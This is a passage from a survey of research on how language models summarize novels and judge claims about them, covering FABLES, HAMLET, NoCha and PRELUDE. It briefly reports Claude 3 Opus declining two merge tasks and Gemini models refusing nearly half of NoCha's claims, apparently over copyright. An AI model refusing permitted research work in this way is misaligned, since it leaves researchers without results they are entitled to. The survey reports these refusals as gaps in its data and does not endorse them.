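Claude 3 Opus was clearly the most accurate, but it could read nearly all of these books in one piece, so its lead could reflect either a better model or the advantage of reading the whole story at once. Longer pieces can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 Turbo did no better than GPT-4 despite reading pieces about 50 times as long.

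The figures for Claude 3 Opus exclude two books for which it declined to produce a merged summary. The reason given for one of them, *The Guest*, was that one of the two summaries to be merged described only a table of contents or similar material. With the claims about those two books included, about 89% of the model's claims are faithful.

Even when 90% of claims are faithful, a typical summary of 23 claims contains about two doubtful ones. Readers rated every claim faithful in only four of the 130 summaries, and none of those four came from Claude 3 Opus. These results apply to models from early 2024 and do not show how accurate current models are. The study remains useful mainly for the kinds of mistake it recorded.

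### What the false claims were about

Kim and colleagues classified 205 of the 247 false claims and set aside the rest as unclear. The largest group, 38.6%, concerned a state, such as a character's traits, situation or relationships. In one summary of the fantasy novel *Divine Rivals*, Roman Kitt's father was pressing him to join the family business. According to the reader, the father was actually paying bribes to get Roman his dream job.

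Another 31.5% concerned events. One summary of *Yellowface* described a mother confronting the woman who stole her daughter's manuscript, but the book has no such confrontation. Causes and effects made up 11.2%, and high-level claims about theme, setting or narrative style made up another 11.2%. The remaining 7.5% concerned characters' thoughts and feelings.

The researchers also recorded what it took to refute each claim. A direct statement in the book was enough for 36.8% of the claims, and 50.2% required indirect reasoning. The rest depended on subjective judgment or on information from outside the story.

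The researchers classified only the false claims, so their results don't show whether the models were more likely to go wrong when they had to combine evidence. Indirect reasoning may be just as common among the true claims, because a summary condenses a lot of text into each sentence, and perhaps half of all its claims take several steps to check. The "indirect" label also includes claims that readers rejected because nothing in the book supported them, which is different from connecting two distant chapters. For Claude 3 Opus, a direct statement was enough to refute eight of the 12 false claims classified, although 12 is too few to say much about the model.

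### Automatic checking of the same claims

Human checking cost about $40 per summary, so Kim and colleagues tested whether models could do it instead. They used seven of the shorter books, with 654 claims that readers had judged faithful and 69 judged unfaithful. Models received one claim at a time, with some evidence, and had to answer true or false.

The results are F1 scores, calculated with the same formula as for shared words. For false claims, P is now the share of claims the model called false that were false, and R is the share of false claims that the model called false. The score for true claims works the same way. The last row of the table is a calculated baseline.

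| Evidence | Model | F1, true claims | F1, false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Readers' quotations | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Five passages found by keyword search | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| Whole book | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| Whole book | Claude 3 Opus | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| None, every claim called true | – | 0.95 | 0 |

The high scores for true claims mean little, because more than 90% of the claims were true and labeling every claim true would score 0.95. Finding the false claims was harder, and even Claude 3 Opus was too unreliable at it to replace the readers.

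Giving the model the whole book worked better than giving it selected passages, as it did for most of the large models in SagaScale. It also worked better than giving it the quotations that readers had picked as evidence. Those quotations were often short and referred to characters only as "he" or "she", so they made little sense without the surrounding text. Some readers couldn't find a suitable quotation for the broadest claims, and one said that an accurate citation for a claim about the writing style would be the entire book.

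This experiment gives better evidence that claims requiring several steps of reasoning are harder, because it has the baseline that the analysis of the summaries lacked. About 75% of the false claims that the two models accepted as true after reading the whole book required several steps, compared with 62.8% overall in the seven books. But the sample had only 69 false claims, so the 12-point difference is suggestive at most.

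### What the summaries left out

Readers in FABLES also commented on each summary as a whole, and omissions were among their most common complaints. They mentioned important omissions in 52% of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus, 65% each for GPT-4 and Mixtral, 81% for GPT-4 Turbo and 85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These figures are probably too low, because nobody asked the readers to list every omission.

Kim and colleagues sorted the omissions into events, characters, relationships, themes, and "attributes", which are details about any of these. Missing events were the most common type for most models, affecting from 33% of summaries (Claude 3 Opus) to 65% (GPT-3.5 Turbo). Missing attributes affected 17% to 38%. For example, one summary of *Divine Rivals* never mentioned that Roman is also Carver, the heroine's mysterious pen pal, a single fact on which much of the romance depends.

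The share of summaries that also had problems with the order of events ranged from a third for Claude 3 Opus to 62% for Mixtral. Material outside the story, such as acknowledgments and author biographies, misled some models. Mixtral ended its summary of *Divine Rivals* with the author's thanks to her agents and editors. Another summary included an invented theme about the digital age, apparently because the book's last pages listed the author's social media accounts.

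The readers' comments also suggested that some summaries give too much attention to the ending and too little to the beginning. The problem affected at least 20% of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus and 7.7% of those by GPT-4 Turbo, though that is only about five and two summaries, respectively. These two models read the books in the largest pieces, and a similar problem appeared when Claude 2 summarized *A History of Burning*. A model that merges many small summaries is less likely to overemphasize the ending, because each part of the book is first summarized separately. The bias may therefore have become visible only when models began to read most of a book at once.

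### Accuracy by position in the text

A summary can also be less accurate about some parts of a text than about others. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, tested this on six collections of news stories, scientific papers and similar material. They divided each text into documents or sections and used MiniCheck, a small checking model, to compare every summary sentence with each of them. A sentence's score was its highest for any one document, so a sentence about the third document didn't lose points for having no support in the first. They could then compare how accurately summaries reported documents in different positions.

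Summaries were often most accurate about the beginning and end of the input and least accurate about the middle. In other cases, they were most accurate about the beginning. As Wan and colleagues added documents, the summaries became less faithful, but beyond a certain length they improved again because the models concentrated on the end. Telling a model to focus on a particular part helped moderately. Merging and updating, the two methods from *BooookScore*, made the summaries less faithful.

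It is unclear how much of this applies to novels. In five of the six collections, the texts averaged between 800 and 7,600 words. The sixth averaged about 88,000 words, close to the length of a novel, but each text consisted of 100 separate documents. A reader can understand one of these documents without reading the earlier ones, which is rarely true of a novel's chapters.

The checking model was also weak. In a preliminary test, it averaged 63.3% accuracy on a measure that weights faithful and unfaithful summaries equally, so guessing would score 50%. An unreliable checker makes patterns harder to detect, but it wouldn't obviously create a dip in the middle.

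### Themes and details

In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that models report a book's themes more reliably than its small details, which is evidence against the idea that local facts are the easy part. Their test, HAMLET, uses 16 novels, mostly from 2025, averaging 101,000 tokens. They cut each novel into 4,000-token passages and had GPT-4o arrange each passage's key facts in two trees, an analytical one about meaning and a narrative one about what happens. In each tree, the *root* is the passage's central theme, the *branches* are its subtopics or supporting events, and the *leaves* are specific facts.

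GPT-4o then wrote one question for each tree, or 814 in all. The models read the whole novel and wrote a short summary in response to each question. GPT-4o checked which facts from the tree appeared in that summary. Recall at each level is

recall = (facts at that level that appear in the summary) / (all facts at that level)

The table gives the range across six models from 2024, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

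| Level | Recall, analytical trees | Recall, narrative trees |
|---|---|---|
| Root | 0.76–0.90 | 0.77–0.95 |
| Branch | 0.43–0.54 | 0.43–0.64 |
| Leaf | 0.11–0.27 | 0.15–0.38 |

The models usually mentioned the theme but left out most of the details. Deng and colleagues conclude that models struggle with fine-grained comprehension. They also found that recall was lower for passages between 20% and 80% of the way through the book, especially for leaves, where it was up to 0.10 lower than near the beginning or end. The weakness in the middle therefore also appears with actual novels, although recall here measures what the models mention, not whether it is true.

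However, low recall in a summary is different from failing to verify a fact. A model checking the claim that Emily Sparrow is pregnant is given the fact and only needs to compare it with the book. To mention the pregnancy in a summary, the model must find it unprompted and rate it important enough to include in the limited space. A person who knows that Emily is pregnant might still leave it out of a short answer about someone else. Georgiou and colleagues also found, using scrambled stories, that people recognize the clauses of a story more easily than they produce them.

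The trees contain an average of 27 facts each, and most summaries are supposed to omit the smaller ones, so a model that left out every leaf might just be summarizing well. A lack of room doesn't seem to explain the omissions, because Deng and colleagues found almost no correlation between the length of an answer and its recall. The models may still have left out details in favor of other material. Asking them directly about the missing facts would show whether they had overlooked them or only left them out, but the test doesn't include this step.

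The models mentioned few details, but HAMLET's accuracy scores suggest that they understood those at least as well as the themes. On the narrative trees, an average of 59.7% of the sentences that matched a leaf were faithful, compared with 50.1% of those that matched a root. On the analytical trees, the averages were 59.0% and 57.5%.

The low accuracy overall may be partly due to the method. GPT-4o compared each sentence only with the 4,000-token passage the question was based on, because using the whole book would have cost more. A sentence that correctly drew on another chapter could therefore count as unsupported, which would penalize a model for connecting distant parts of the story.

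Even a root in HAMLET is the theme of a single passage, so every fact is local by the definitions used here, and the levels don't correspond to evidence scope. GPT-4o also wrote each question with the tree in its prompt, so the question probably revealed some of the theme. The results show that models left small facts out of their answers much more often than broad ones. This doesn't conflict with the claim that models verify local facts more easily than claims about the whole book, because HAMLET has no whole-book claims.

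### Which chapters a summary covers

Hicke and colleagues also measured coverage in their nine more recent models' summaries of 150 novels. They matched each sentence in these summaries, and in Wikipedia's, to the chapters it described. They then counted the chapters each summary skipped and calculated the average position in the book of the events it described, from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end. The table shows the results for the two largest models, two smaller ones and Wikipedia.

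| Author of summary | Sentences | Chapters skipped (%) | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's authors | 38.5 | 22 | 0.54 |
| GPT 5.4 | 49.2 | 17 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.0 | 24 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 18.5 | 38 | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.7 | 35 | 0.49 |

GPT 5.4's summaries skipped fewer chapters than Wikipedia's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's skipped only slightly more with far fewer sentences. By this measure, the best models of early 2026 no longer leave out large parts of a book the way Claude 2 did with *A History of Burning*. GPT 5.4's summaries are longer than Wikipedia's, which gives them more room to mention every chapter, but length alone isn't enough. Llama 4 Scout's summaries were even longer and still skipped 35% of chapters.

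Each model's figures combine summaries written from the full text with summaries written from only the title and author. Across all nine models, summaries skipped 27% of chapters when the model had the text and 42% when it didn't, so GPT 5.4 probably skipped fewer than 17% when it had the text.

Having the text also moved the average position later, from 0.53 to between 0.56 and 0.57, so the models placed more weight on the ending when they read the book than when they relied on memory. This made their summaries less like Wikipedia's, although having the text made them more similar in most other respects.

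The shift toward the ending is small. The novels have 32 chapters on average, so a difference of 0.03 moves the center of the summary by about one chapter. Wikipedia's summaries also lean slightly toward the second half. However, an average doesn't show how evenly a summary covers the book, and Hicke and colleagues found that GPT 5.4's summaries had a clear peak in the last part of the book, while Wikipedia's were fairly even throughout. This peak and the complaints from readers in FABLES make it likely that the preference for endings is real. The new figures suggest that the strongest models emphasize the ending without ignoring the beginning.

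A difference this small also depends on accurate matching. GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, matched the summary sentences to chapters by reading one chapter at a time together with the summary. Its F1 score was 80 out of 100 against the matches of two human experts. Random errors would mostly cancel out over 150 novels, but a systematic tendency to match sentences to later chapters would not. The experts checked only Wikipedia summaries of four novels. GPT 5.4's sentences cover more chapters on average than Wikipedia's (2.7 compared with 1.9), so they may be harder to match, and nobody measured how accurately the model matched them.

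Wikipedia is a questionable standard too. Several people usually contribute to each summary, and they may not give every chapter the weight it deserves. A typical novel also resolves its main conflicts near the end, so a summary that dwells on the last chapters isn't necessarily worse. Readers who know the books, like those in FABLES, would need to judge whether 0.57 is too late, and Hicke and colleagues didn't ask any to assess the summaries.

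The summaries that models wrote from the text also mostly followed the order of the book. Only those by the two weakest models, Qwen 2.5 7B and GLM 4 9B, were consistently less orderly than Wikipedia's. This suggests that order is less of a problem than it was in 2024, although the complaints about chronology in FABLES are a different measure, since a summary can follow the order of the chapters and still misplace an event.

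### Attention while writing a summary

When a model writes a token, its *attention mechanism* gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much that token contributes. Hicke and colleagues used these weights to see which chapters a model drew on as it wrote each sentence of a summary. They tested one small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, on four novels, with two versions of the instructions. They could use only eight of its layers because the attention in the others can't be traced to particular parts of the text.

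For 63% of sentences, the chapter with the most attention was one that the sentence described. The share varied widely between novels:

| Novel | Chapters | Basic instructions (%) | With Wikipedia's guidelines (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carmilla* | 17 | 86 | 95 |
| *Kazan* | 27 | 75 | 79 |
| *Kim* | 15 | 41 | 70 |
| *Rookwood* | 51 | 25 | 33 |

All these figures are better than chance. Hicke and colleagues suggest that the model has more trouble directing its attention to the right chapter in longer books, and that this may contribute to poor summaries. (*Kim* has few chapters, but they are much longer than those of *Carmilla*.) But some decline is to be expected, because picking the right chapter is harder when there are more to choose from.

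Adding Wikipedia's guidelines for writing plot summaries raised the figure for *Kim* from 41% to 70% with the same model. The problem therefore depends at least partly on the instructions, not only on the book's length. A sentence about how a story turns out may also need to draw on several chapters, so attention to an earlier chapter could mean that the model is connecting events rather than missing the right passage.

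## True and false claims about recent novels: the NoCha test

Most of the claims in FABLES were true, so a model could score well by labeling every claim true. NoCha (short for "a novel challenge") avoids this problem by pairing its claims. It has 1,001 pairs about 67 books. A model receives the whole book with one claim at a time and gets credit for a pair only if it labels both claims correctly.

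### How readers wrote the claims

Twenty-three people wrote claims about books they had already read. Eighteen were freelancers and five were volunteers, including three of the researchers. Four of the books are classics, such as *The Great Gatsby*, and the rest came out in 2023 or 2024. The books range from about 49,000 to about 336,000 tokens. They include several short-story collections and, although the test is meant for fiction, one book of essays.

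For each pair, a reader wrote a true claim of about one sentence, then a false version of it, and explained why the second was false. In the guidelines, the researchers asked for false claims that were partly true and hard to check, discouraged simply replacing one name with another, and said they wanted pairs that would be tricky for a model. As with NovelQA's templates, the scores therefore don't show how well a model would judge the things people ordinarily say about a novel. Good pairs became much harder to think of after the first 10 or 15, so there are only about 15 per book.

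About 30% of the pairs contain one claim written by a model. To train the readers, the researchers gave them false claims written by models, some from FABLES, and had them write true counterparts. Some of these claims are probably mistakes a model made while summarizing a book. Other models may mislabel such mistakes as true more often than ones a person invented.

To see how well people do, Karpinska and colleagues had new readers label 152 claims about six of the books, with one reader for each book. The readers agreed with the original labels on 148 claims (97.4%). The paper reports agreement on 72 of the 76 pairs of claims (94.7%), but it describes disagreements in only two pairs. In one of these, the reader had reversed both labels. If the same happened in the other, the correct figure would be 74 of 76.

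The two disagreements don't suggest any trouble understanding the larger story. One was about whether a couple had been engaged for two years or three, which the book mentions only once. The other arose because the original writer had confused *The Great Gatsby* with a film version.

The comparison may be slightly unfair to the models. All but one of the new readers had written claims about other books, so they knew how the pairs worked. The readers also labeled the claims in a spreadsheet, where they may have seen both claims in a pair together. But no model in the original study came close to either human figure, and these advantages seem too small to explain the gap.

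### The reagents key

The example pair on NoCha's website comes from *The Tainted Cup*, a fantasy mystery by Robert Jackson Bennett. A character named Nusis, who has the skills of an "Apoth", studies a "reagents key" found in Rona's wooden chest. The true claim is that despite her skills, Nusis can't work out what type of portal the key opens. The false claim is that she uses her skills and succeeds. The reader explains that Nusis fails because the object is actually the cure for dappleglass poisoning, not a key.

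The two claims share Nusis, her skills, the key and the chest, and differ only on whether Nusis succeeds. A model that only checks whether the book contains the shared details will find support for both claims and label both true. A model that wrongly doubts one of those details will label both false, as did the model that denied that the key had been in the chest. To get the pair right for the right reason, a model has to judge whether Nusis succeeds.

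It is less clear how much of the book this requires. If one scene states that Nusis failed, a model can label both claims from that scene without learning that the object is a cure, which explains her failure. A claim about something central to the plot can therefore be checkable from a single scene. Knowing that the object is a cure could even be a disadvantage. Under the prompt, models must answer "false" if any part of a statement is false, and the true claim mentions a portal that the key opens. A model that knew about the cure and applied the rule strictly might reject that claim.

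### Scores in 2024

Karpinska and colleagues tested six commercial models and five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The table shows the commercial models and Command R, the best open-weight model. The columns for pairs with the same label and pairs with two wrong labels are calculated from the published totals.

| Model | Pairs judged | True claims right (%) | False claims right (%) | Same label for both (%) | Both labels wrong (%) | Pair accuracy (%) |
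|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 617 | 77.5 | 75.9 | 41.8 | 2.4 | 55.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 937 | 82.2 | 64.7 | 48.0 | 2.6 | 49.4 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 514 | 59.7 | 83.7 | 47.5 | 4.5 | 48.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 937 | 55.3 | 83.5 | 56.8 | 2.2 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 617 | 57.2 | 78.8 | 55.6 | 4.2 | 40.2 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 515 | 51.7 | 78.1 | 61.4 | 4.5 | 34.2 |
| Command R | 445 | 59.3 | 52.8 | 73.0 | 7.4 | 19.6 |

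None of the open-weight models reached the 25% expected from guessing. Command R came closest, scoring 22.5% on a simpler prompt that asked only for the answer.

The models judged different numbers of pairs because some books didn't fit in their context windows. The two Gemini models also refused to process nearly half of the claims, probably because of copyright. These gaps don't seem to have distorted the comparison much, since the six commercial models ranked in the same order on the 354 pairs they all judged as they did overall. GPT-4o scored 58.2% on those shared pairs.

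The main prompt asked for an explanation of up to one paragraph and then the answer. In a trial with 176 pairs, moving the explanation after the answer or leaving it out made little difference. GPT-4o scored 50.0% when it explained first, 48.3% when it explained afterwards and 49.4% when it gave only the answer. Claude 3 Opus scored 39.8% each time, although it got different pairs right. Asking for an explanation first doesn't guarantee that a model will reason before deciding. In the full test, the words "true" or "false" appeared in the first sentence of 68% of Claude 3 Opus's explanations, but in only 1% of GPT-4o's.

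### Why a score can fall below chance

A model that guesses at random will label both claims correctly in 25% of pairs, both incorrectly in 25%, and exactly one correctly in the other 50%. Each pair has a true claim and a false claim that contradict each other, so a model that gets exactly one right has labeled both true or both false.

The published totals are enough to work out how often this happened. Let T be the number of true claims a model labeled correctly, F the number of false claims it labeled correctly, and B the number of pairs in which it got both right. T + F counts each fully correct pair twice and each half-correct pair once, so

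pairs with the same label = T + F − 2B

For GPT-4o, this is 478 + 468 − 2 × 344 = 258 of 617 pairs. For Command R, it is 264 + 235 − 2 × 87 = 325 of 445. Dividing by the number of pairs and rearranging gives

pair accuracy = (t + f − s) / 2

where t is accuracy on true claims, f is accuracy on false claims, and s is the share of pairs with the same label. For random guessing, all three are 50%, and pair accuracy is 25%. For Command R, t is 59.3%, f is 52.8% and s is 73.0%, which gives just under 20%.

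Command R was therefore slightly better than chance at judging single claims, with an average of 56%. It fell below chance on pairs because it usually failed to distinguish the two claims. If it had judged the two claims in each pair independently, with the same accuracy, it would have got about 31% of pairs right. Its answers apparently depended more on what the claims had in common than on how they differed.

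Gemma-10M, a small open-weight model, had the lowest score, 3.9%, because it often produced computer code that contained neither "true" nor "false". The researchers counted these responses as wrong.

By the same arithmetic, GPT-4o looks better than its pair accuracy suggests. It reversed both labels in only 15 pairs, so when it gave the two claims different labels, it was right 96% of the time. If it had been asked to pick the true claim in each pair, and had guessed at random whenever it had given both the same label, it would have been right about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

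Pair accuracy depends partly on how readily a model accepts a claim, so two models that understand a book equally well could get different scores. Claude 3 Opus accepted too many false claims, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected too many true ones. However, a reader who has followed a story should rarely accept two contradictory claims, and GPT-4o gave both claims the same label in two out of five pairs.

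### Accuracy by evidence scope

NoCha's most direct evidence on whether claims about the whole story are harder for models comes from 121 pairs of claims about eight books. Four readers each took two books and labeled each claim by how much of the book its evidence spans. When the two claims in a pair had different labels, the pair received the broader one. The numbers of pairs below are calculated from the published percentages.

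| Evidence scope | Pairs | Correct answers, six commercial models | Pair accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 15 | 49 of 82 | 59.8 |
| One passage | 48 | 101 of 212 | 47.6 |
| Whole book | 58 | 104 of 250 | 41.6 |

Accuracy falls as scope widens, but the evidence for this is weaker than the number of answers suggests. Up to six models judged each of only 15 sentence-level pairs. If one pair is unusually easy, most models will get it right, which adds several correct answers but reveals little about sentence-level claims in general.

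By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the 18-point difference between sentence-level and whole-book pairs would run from about 6 to 30 points if all the answers were independent. If all the models always succeeded or failed together, there would in effect be only 15 sentence-level results to compare with 58 whole-book results, and the interval would run from about −10 to 46 points. The right width is somewhere between these two. Karpinska and colleagues used statistical models that allow for repeated answers to the same pair, but no analysis can make up for having so few sentence-level pairs.

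The comparison also depends on whether both narrower scopes count as local, as they do here. Models got 51.0% of the local pairs right and 41.6% of the whole-book pairs. But they scored only six points lower on whole-book pairs than on pairs that required one passage, a difference that could easily be chance even if all the answers were independent.

"Whole book" is a broad category. Under the guidelines, readers were to use it when the necessary information was scattered through the text, and to use "passage" when the information fit within three or four paragraphs. "Whole book" could therefore include both a pair that requires two scenes from neighboring chapters and a pair that requires following a character from beginning to end. There are no separate scores for these cases.

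NoCha's results are consistent with the view that the models of 2024 verified local facts more easily than claims about the whole story, but do not firmly establish it. They show more clearly that local claims were also difficult. The six models averaged only about 60% on pairs of claims that a reader could settle with a sentence or two from the book, even though GPT-4 Turbo could find a planted sentence every time. This gap may exist partly because planted sentences stand out from the text around them, but the strict scoring and the readers' efforts to write tricky claims probably also contributed.

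Researchers disagree about what the claims test. Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) describe them in *PRELUDE* as summaries or conclusions of the story, which a model might be able to judge without following the whole text. But Pham, Chang and Iyyer (2025) suspect in *CLIPPER* that many depend on details too small to appear in a chapter outline. If so, a model could understand the plot well and still fail many pairs.

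### Mistakes in labels and explanations

Some of the published mistakes do involve failing to connect distant parts of a book. One false claim about Benjamin Stevenson's *Everyone on the Train Is a Suspect* was that none of the writers on the train joined an excursion to a gorge, because they had to stay for a festival event. Claude 3 Opus labeled it true, citing a description of the chairs set out for the festival. The passage was relevant, but the model overlooked Juliet, an accomplished writer who went on the excursion. The book later reveals that the festival had originally invited her.

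GPT-4o made a different kind of mistake about the same novel. It rejected the true claim that Wyatt apologizes to Ernest because he believes that McTavish left him a negative review. GPT-4o's reason was that the book later reveals that Ernest's agent was behind the review, but at the time of the apology everyone thought McTavish had written it. GPT-4o used information from a later part of the book but failed to distinguish what was true from what a character believed, a distinction that the situation models psychologists describe have to preserve.

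In other cases, the model seems to have found the evidence but drawn no conclusion from it. Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote that the book never explicitly identifies the father of Emily Sparrow's child. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected a true claim about Nora Roberts's *Inheritance* that described a ghost called Clover as benevolent. It wrote that Clover plays music and helps the heroine, but that the text does not explicitly call her benevolent. The instruction to reject a claim if any part of it is false may partly explain these responses. A model that accepts only what the text states explicitly will do badly on claims that require inference, even if it has found all the relevant passages.

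These are selected examples, so they don't show how common each kind of mistake was. There are counts for a different problem, faulty explanations behind correct labels, from the researchers' own check of 293 explanations:

| Model | Explanations with errors | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 13 of 77 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 69 | 21.7 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 13 of 46 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 27 of 60 | 45.0 |
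| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 27 of 41 | 65.9 |

In one false claim about *Inheritance*, Owen Poole is the cousin of a man named Trey. In the book, he is the heroine's cousin. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not in the table because the researchers tested it later, correctly labeled the claim false. But its explanation repeated that Owen was Trey's cousin and gave a wrong reason for the label, that Owen wasn't trying to solve the book's mystery. In another case, GPT-4o supported a correct label with a quotation about one character grabbing another by the neck. Neither the quotation nor the attack is in the book.

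False claims seem especially prone to this problem, because a model can reject one for any reason. Pairing helps, since a model that invents an objection to a shared detail will probably reject the true claim too, but the model may apply the objection only to the false claim. Models probably got some pairs right through faulty reasoning, but we can't tell how many from the error rates above, which are for single claims.

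### Invented worlds and familiar books

Genre affected accuracy about as much as evidence scope did. The six commercial models together got 56.4% of pairs right for historical novels, 46.8% for contemporary ones and 38.8% for speculative fiction, which includes fantasy and science fiction. Every model did best on historical fiction and worst on speculative fiction. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that models can use information from their training when a story is set in the real world, but must get the rules of an invented world from the book itself.

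General knowledge suggests that a key opens something, for example, but the key in *The Tainted Cup* is a cure, which a model can learn only from the book. The rules of an invented world are often spread over many chapters, so the models' weakness with speculative fiction may be better evidence about global reasoning than the small sample of scope labels. But the researchers didn't compare scope across genres, and readers may simply have found it easier to write hard claims about these books.

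Length could also play a part, because the speculative books are the longest, averaging 148,000 tokens. But it can't explain the whole pattern, because models did better on the historical books, which average 133,000 tokens, than on the contemporary ones, which average 115,000. Accuracy also didn't decline consistently as books got longer. Three models did slightly worse on books of 75,000 to 127,000 tokens than on shorter ones, while Gemini Pro 1.5 did worst on the shortest. Longer books also tend to have more complicated plots, so comparing different books can't isolate the effect of length. The researchers' comparison of single short stories with whole collections isolates it better, because it uses the same claims for both.

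Having probably seen a novel in training was evidently not enough for a model to judge closely matched claims about it. GPT-4o did get 11 of 15 pairs right for *The Great Gatsby*, well above its average. But Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could take in three of the four classics, and comparing their scores with and without the classics shows that Claude 3 Opus got 24 of 48 pairs right, almost exactly its usual rate, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got only 11, far below its average. Books from 2023 were also not consistently easier than books from 2024, which the models were less likely to have seen in training.

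### Excerpts in place of the whole book

Karpinska and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with retrieval. A keyword search ranked excerpts from the book by how well they matched the claim, and GPT-4o received the top 5, 25 or 50, which averaged 285 words each. On average, even 50 excerpts contained 17% of a book. The table shows pair accuracy for all 1,001 pairs and for the 121 pairs with scope labels.

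| Excerpts | All pairs (%) | One or two sentences (%) | One passage (%) | Whole book (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.2 | 46.7 | 22.9 | 25.9 |
| 25 | 44.1 | 66.7 | 43.8 | 29.3 |
| 50 | 49.7 | 73.3 | 45.8 | 41.4 |

With 50 excerpts, GPT-4o did better than any other model did with the whole book, but it did better still with the whole book. On the pairs that all the commercial models judged, it scored 51.0% with the excerpts and 58.2% with the full text. This agrees with the results for most of the large models in SagaScale and with the experiment in FABLES.

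The difference between scopes is larger here than in the main results. Given 50 excerpts, GPT-4o got 11 of the 15 sentence-level pairs right but only 24 of the 58 whole-book pairs. These figures come from one model, so each pair is counted only once, but 15 pairs is still a small sample.

The reason for the difference is less certain. GPT-4o needed several pieces of evidence to judge a whole-book claim, and the search may have missed one. The excerpts also came in order of relevance instead of story order, which Karpinska and colleagues think made global reasoning harder. Going from 25 to 50 excerpts raised accuracy by 12 points on whole-book pairs but by only two on passage-level pairs, which suggests missing evidence was at least part of the problem. The results show that selected excerpts are a poor basis for judging claims about a whole book, but they don't show that GPT-4o would have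 failed to connect the evidence if it had received all of it.

Accuracy on single claims supports the same conclusion. With five excerpts, GPT-4o correctly labeled 90.0% of false claims but only 33.7% of true ones, apparently because it rejected claims that the excerpts didn't support. With 50 excerpts, it correctly labeled 79.6% of false claims and 65.7% of true ones.

### Scores since 2024

The team keeps a leaderboard on NoCha's website, but later scores are harder to find. In February 2025, Pham and colleagues reported that o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, led with 67.4%. That was about 12 points higher than GPT-4o's score in the original study, but far below either estimate of the human pair score.

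More reasoning doesn't seem to be enough, however. Pham and colleagues trained small open-weight models on claims about books and had Karpinska test them on NoCha. The best scored 32.4%, which still beat o1-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models.

Changes to the test also complicate comparisons over time. *Genie Lamp A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*, an unofficial copy of a later version of the website, reports that Karpinska and colleagues added 164 pairs about 13 more books in November 2024. They tested the new pairs only on models that had scored above chance on the original set, and usually only on the latest version of each model. When collecting the new claims, they put more emphasis on reasoning over long stretches of text and kept only their best writers. The new pairs are therefore probably harder, and scores that include them aren't directly comparable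 with those from the original study.

The team keeps most of the pairs private so that developers can't train models on them. Other researchers can test models only on a public sample about the classics, unless the team runs the test for them. *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (2025), a study of retrieval, reused NoCha's prompt, so the test was still in use at the end of 2025.

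In August 2025, Yu and colleagues wrote that models had largely solved the public sample. This may reflect real progress, since 2024 models did not consistently do well on the classics. But the sample's claims have been online since 2024, and later models may have been trained on them, along with the books and decades of commentary. A high score on the public sample is therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle an unfamiliar novel.

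The leading models of late 2026 appear to have no published scores on the full set. Even if the team tested them on the original pairs, the results would be hard to interpret because the books are no longer recent. A fair test of current models would need new novels and people who have read them.

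## Judging whether new material fits a story

NoCha's claims describe events in a book, so a model can often look for the scene that a claim is about. Yu and colleagues designed PRELUDE to prevent this. The model reads a short, invented piece of backstory about a character and decides whether it is consistent with the novel. The invented events take place before the novel begins, so the model has no matching scene to find and has to work out what the events would mean for the rest of the story.

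Several of the backstories are about Faria, the learned old prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*. In one, he joins the Jesuits, goes to Goa and secretly studies an ancient Indian medical text, which prepares him for his later expertise in poisons. This contradicts the novel, because Faria never shows any such expertise and doesn't speak Hindi. No single passage can establish that a character never shows a skill, so a reader needs to know everything Faria does in the book. (The real priest behind the character did come from Goa, but the people who labeled the backstories had to ignore the real people behind characters.) In another backstory, Faria enters the University of Bologna at 12 and causes a sensation by deciphering an alchemist's manuscript. The novel doesn't mention this, but it suits such a learned man, and the correct label is "consistent". To reject a third, a reader needs some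 history to work out that Faria was arrested while Napoleon was still emperor, and therefore before the Bourbon Restoration.

### How many items need the whole book

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, wrote the backstories as outlines, and each point in an outline became one item. Four people who had read the books several times labeled 795 items about 40 characters, at about 10 minutes per item. The 13 books, some in English and some in Chinese, range from *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* to *Rebecca*.

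| Label | Meaning | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Contradict, local | A detail in the novel directly rules it out | 94 |
| Contradict, global | It makes the plot or a character's motives unreasonable, or clashes with the novel's style | 267 |
| Consistent, core | It fills in something the novel leaves out | 270 |
| Consistent, irrelevant | It is a side story that conflicts with nothing | 164 |

A new scene in which a general learns magic that lets his army march faster would, for example, clash with the style of *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. Nothing in the plot rules this out, but the novel is largely realistic and its generals never use magic.

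Yu and colleagues report that 88% of the items require evidence from several parts of the book. That is also the share of items that are not local contradictions (701 of 795), so the figure apparently includes every consistent item. Being sure that a backstory is consistent does require considering the whole book. But a model that misses every contradiction will also label the consistent items correctly, and they make up 55% of the full set. Performance on the 267 global contradictions, about a third of the items, is better evidence of whole-book understanding.

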